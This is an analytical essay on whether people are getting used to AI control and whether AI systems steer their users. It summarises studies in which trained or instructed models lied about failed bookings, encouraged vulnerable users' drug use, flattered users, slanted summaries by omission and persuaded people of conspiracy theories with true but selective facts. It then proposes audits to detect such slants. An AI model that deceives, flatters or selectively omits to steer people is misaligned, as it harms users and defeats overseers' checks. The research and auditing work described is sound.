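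On the third reading, level concern is itself a warning. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so people who judged it by a constant standard might have become far more concerned. If people instead judge AI against the recent past, as they seem to judge the weather, their concern could stay level however much AI improved. The wording of Pew's question makes this comparison easy, because it asks about the "increased" use of AI without giving a starting date. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that opinions are changing more slowly than the technology, and have shifted little since ChatGPT arrived.

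A flat line has other possible causes, though. Pew's answers record only which feeling is stronger, so someone who was uneasy in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The growth in anger suggests that this may have happened to some people. Others may not know how far AI has come, in which case they can't have got used to it. Stanford HAI cites a comparison of forecasts in which the public's expectations of AI's abilities matched experts' only 9% of the time, and the public usually predicted slower progress when the two differed. In both 2023 and 2026, Gallup's respondents rated AI as worse than people at every task it asked about, including driving and medical advice, although fewer did so in 2026.

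If more capable AI also makes fewer mistakes, people could reasonably be no more concerned about it than before, because its greater reliability could offset its greater power. People also change their answers when a question names a definite outcome. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

On present evidence, stated opinion in the United States, Britain and Switzerland is not moving towards accepting AI in charge. People's use of AI has probably separated from their approval of it, but this is poorly measured because hardly any survey asks about both for the same task. People's baseline for judging AI may also have shifted, but there is no direct evidence of this, and responses to the fixed scenarios that could have supported it moved the other way. Those responses end in 2024, however,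 before AI agents were common.

### A scenario that stays the same

A survey could separate these readings by asking people every year whether the same case, described in the same words, is acceptable. For example, an AI system refuses a claim for housing benefit, no person looks at the file, and the system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. The description has to include the error rate. Otherwise, people might object less each year simply because they had heard that AI had improved.

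The same survey would describe the most far-reaching use of AI introduced that year and ask people whether they had let an AI handle a personal matter, such as a tax return, without checking the result.

| Reading | Objection to the fixed case | Objection to each year's newest use | Unchecked decisions of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are not desensitised | Steady or rising | Rising as the uses go further | Steady |
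| Use has separated from approval | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Rising |
| The baseline has shifted | Falling | Steady | Steady or rising |

The middle column of answers matters most for detecting a shifted baseline. If people's standards move with the technology, they would object to the newest use about as strongly every year, but the case that shocked them in 2026 would seem ordinary by 2030. Surveying the same people over time would show whether individuals had changed their minds or whether 18-year-olds who had never known anything else were replacing older respondents.

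Pollsters could get a first answer without waiting for years. They could show a random half of their sample a short, factual account of what AI did in public offices in 2021 and what it does now, then ask everybody how concerned they were. If those who had read the account were much more concerned, that would suggest the others had lost sight of how much had changed. But some readers might be learning about the change for the first time, so the survey would also have to ask, before showing the account, what people thought AI had been doing in 2021.

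## Whether AI systems already steer their users, and how it can be detected

Surveys can show that people have become more willing to let AI decide, but researchers have to study the AI systems to find out whether those systems contributed to the change. They have found that training can reward an AI for changing its users, and that current models that are given a hidden goal can shift people's decisions. Nobody has shown that a deployed system is deliberately leading its users towards handing control to AI.

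### How training can reward changing the user

Suppose a company judges a recommendation system by how well it predicts what users will click. The system can score better by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) regard making users more predictable as cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it.

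Whether a system learns to cheat like this depends on the training method. A system that learns only from today's clicks isn't rewarded for making tomorrow's users more predictable, so the incentive to do so stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues showed that a routine change of method can reveal it. They added an outer layer of training that ran several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. This layer compared scores over longer periods, so it could favour copies that had made their future task easier. The researchers hadn't changed what counted as a good score. In a simulated news service, the extra layer made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

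The researchers also tried moving each copy between separate environments, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

A small example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, contains an incentive much like the newsfeed AI's. An AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores –100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, exposing him n times gives the AI:

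total score = –100 + 100(n – 1) = 100(n – 2)

The AI loses points if it counts only one exposure, breaks even over two, and gains points over any longer period. Bob ends up satisfied, according to his own ratings, although he would have objected at the start.

Making the AI optimise only for the next reaction would protect Bob but wouldn't remove every such incentive. Clickbait, for example, wins a click today but loses readers' trust later, and only a system that optimises over a longer period would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each rule either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use. This is partly because the same scores could describe a child who hated her first piano lesson and loved all the others, so scores alone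 can't show whether influence was manipulative.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

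In another task, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their personalities. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none from the 2%.

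Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found little wrong with these models. Adding safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained models sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Williams and colleagues built the weaknesses into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

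In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company later said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was obvious and widespread. It would have been much harder to notice if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

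### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to identify conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because they can rarely tell from a transcript what the person did next.

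Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm to people's beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of harm to their actions in 0.018%. Some people, for example, sent a message that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it.

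In most of the conversations that risked distorting the user's view of reality, the user led. People asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, then built on its answer when it agreed. Claude seldom invented facts. This pattern looks like the flattery that user ratings reward, and nothing in it suggests that the system was pursuing a goal of its own.

The study also found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the increase, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Personal conversations may also have become a larger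 share of the sample because models made fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people rated conversations to complain about them.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Their ratings were below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it. But their ratings were above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect the harm that people are least likely to notice.

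A company that trained directly on such ratings would be repeating Williams and colleagues' experiment on real people. Developers usually train with a preference model, which predicts how good an answer is, and the researchers tested one on 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model did little to discourage them.

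The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. They also examined each conversation separately, so if an assistant had nudged one person slightly in each of 200 conversations, Claude would probably have classified all 200 as harmless.

### Models that favour AI

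Language models lean towards recommending AI, which matters to the gradual manipulation hypothesis. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. There is no correct rate at which to recommend AI, and it may well be a sensible choice for a new company.

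The researchers therefore also asked the models for estimates they could check. When they changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a related AI title, the models' salary estimates rose by 10%. In the matched pairs of real jobs, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes award, by about 28% more than they did for similar computing programmes. All 11 models showed both biases.

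The bias in Trabelsi and colleagues' results is much less than a plan to extend AI's control. A system with such a plan would concentrate on people who had authority to give, try something else when an approach failed, and perhaps behave differently during a test. The results can be explained without any of this behaviour. A likely explanation is that the models learned from text that is enthusiastic about AI, as much recent business writing is.

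Even so, a bias shared by many models could have some of the same effects as a plan. If a manager asks how to clear a backlog of benefit claims and every chatbot recommends AI first, she may hand over work sooner than the evidence warrants, and a second opinion from another chatbot would only reassure her. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't ask questions like this. Researchers could ask them, and could also have each model compare its own maker's products with a rival's. A model that picked up its enthusiasm for AI from training text should favour both companies' AI, whereas a model promoting itself should favour its own maker's.

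### Giving a model a hidden goal

Other researchers have tested manipulation directly by giving an AI a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented 233 people with imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, while others had one secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option.

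In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral one, 28% and 36%, but the gap is large either way. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't lead more people to switch.

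More than three-quarters of the people who had a manipulative assistant described it as helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% to 29% of them mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, but fewer than 10% did in the personal scenarios. The decisions were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose and no outside information to check. The experiment therefore probably overstates how easily people would be misled about their own money.

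In two versions of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. When they also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one. When they instead instructed it not to deceive people or invent information, 8.8% still contained one. Appeals to fear and guilt were among its most frequent tactics, but conversations that contained them tended to change people's minds less.

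The evaluation counted eight tactics, including false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform, but not leaving out relevant information. If a benefits assistant omitted a hospital letter from an otherwise accurate summary, the evaluation would count no manipulation. Both experiments covered single sessions, and in both the researchers supplied the goal. The experiments are good evidence of what a dishonest company could do with current models, but they can't show whether a model would develop such a goal through training.

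### Comparing one version with another

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, and began publishing them. The single edit affected what Grok told people around the world, but it was so clumsy that users noticed within hours. By contrast, the stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested waited for a relevant moment, so few of its users could have been sure that anything was wrong.

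Publishing the instructions helps outsiders catch an edit like the one to Grok, if the published version is the one in use, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training. To detect such a slant, an office could keep a fixed set of 2,000 case files, have every new version of its assistant summarise them, and count how many summaries omit a document that helps the claimant.

Suppose the first version omits such a document in 10% of the summaries and a later version in 13%. Chance produces differences of about 1 percentage point between samples of this size, so a gap of 3 points is good evidence of a real change. But if six successive versions each add half a point, no version will look different from the one before, so the office would also have to compare each version with the first. It should store the original summaries, because the supplier may withdraw the old model.

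A version comparison can't detect a slant that was there from the beginning, and the model might recognise the test files. The comparison would also miss a slant that developed only after months of contact with a particular caseworker, unless the test included a copy of what the assistant remembered about her.

### Warning the users

Warning people about AI persuasion makes it much less effective in the short term. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by 48%.

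People who had no warning moved by 8.4 points out of 100 on average. Some of that may have been regression to the mean, since the AI mostly argued against people's initial views. This doesn't undermine the comparison with people who were warned, because the researchers assigned the warning at random. General trust in AI fell by less than 1 point, which could be due to chance. Telling people exactly which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

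The warning is about the right danger, but it may not help much over several months. Participants read it just before a single conversation, whereas office staff would see it every morning and would probably stop noticing it, as people do with security warnings. It also concerned political questions, on which most people know there is another side. A caseworker who remembers that summaries can be selective still doesn't know that this claimant was in hospital. She would have to open the file to find out, and if the warning led her to do that for every claim, the assistant would save her little time.

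### Requiring the AI to be truthful

An obvious defence is to forbid the AI to say anything false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a series of experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the results when the AI was told to argue for the theory. Every model was allowed to lie except the one with the truth rule.

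| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with a truth rule | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | –14.0 |

The truth rule, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, reduced GPT-4o's effect by about two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, its effect was 64% of its usual size. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even without the rule, so a capable model can resist this kind of misuse.

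The remaining persuasion came largely from true statements. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context or place them side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. The table also suggests that telling more lies does little to make an AI more persuasive, since Claude told far fewer lies than Gemini and changed people's minds at least as much.

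People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, but those who used it often were harder to sway. The second finding is evidence against the idea that use simply wears down people's defences. However, the researchers didn't assign people to use AI more or less, so frequent users may have been more resistant to begin with.

Correction also reduced belief. After standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, it rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, and belief in the theory fell to slightly below its level before the first conversation. But this correction came immediately, from a system that could identify the false claims. If a system instead steered someone over months by selecting which true things to say, there would be no false claim to withdraw and no obvious time to intervene.

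A rule against false statements therefore blocks the crudest manipulation but not selective reporting, the kind that matters most in the benefits office. The manager whose assistant told her ten favourable facts out of twenty saw her confidence in it rise from 10% to 41%. Every sentence she read was true, so fact-checking the briefings would not have detected the manipulation.

### Checking what the AI leaves out

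To catch an AI that tells the truth selectively, somebody has to compare what it said with what it could have said. An office whose assistant summarises case files could draw closed files at random and ask an experienced caseworker who hasn't seen the summaries to mark the documents that mattered and say which side each one helped. It could then check whether the marked documents that the assistant left out mostly helped one side.

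Suppose half of the marked documents help the claimant and half count against the claimant. If an even-handed assistant omitted 400 of them, about 200 of those should be helpful to the claimant, give or take 10. If the number is 240, or 60%, chance is very unlikely to explain it, even though the office couldn't prove that any single omission was deliberate. The check would work just as well if the slant came from training that nobody intended to be harmful.

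Small slants are much harder to find. If 52% of the omitted documents helped the claimant, the office would need to examine about 10,000 omissions to be equally sure that something was wrong. Few offices could do that, but a regulator could by pooling samples from every office that uses the same assistant. Spreading the manipulation over several years wouldn't hide it from such a check, because each additional summary adds to the evidence. Since the regulator would choose the files after the assistant had summarised them, the assistant couldn't avoid detection by summarising only the checked files honestly.
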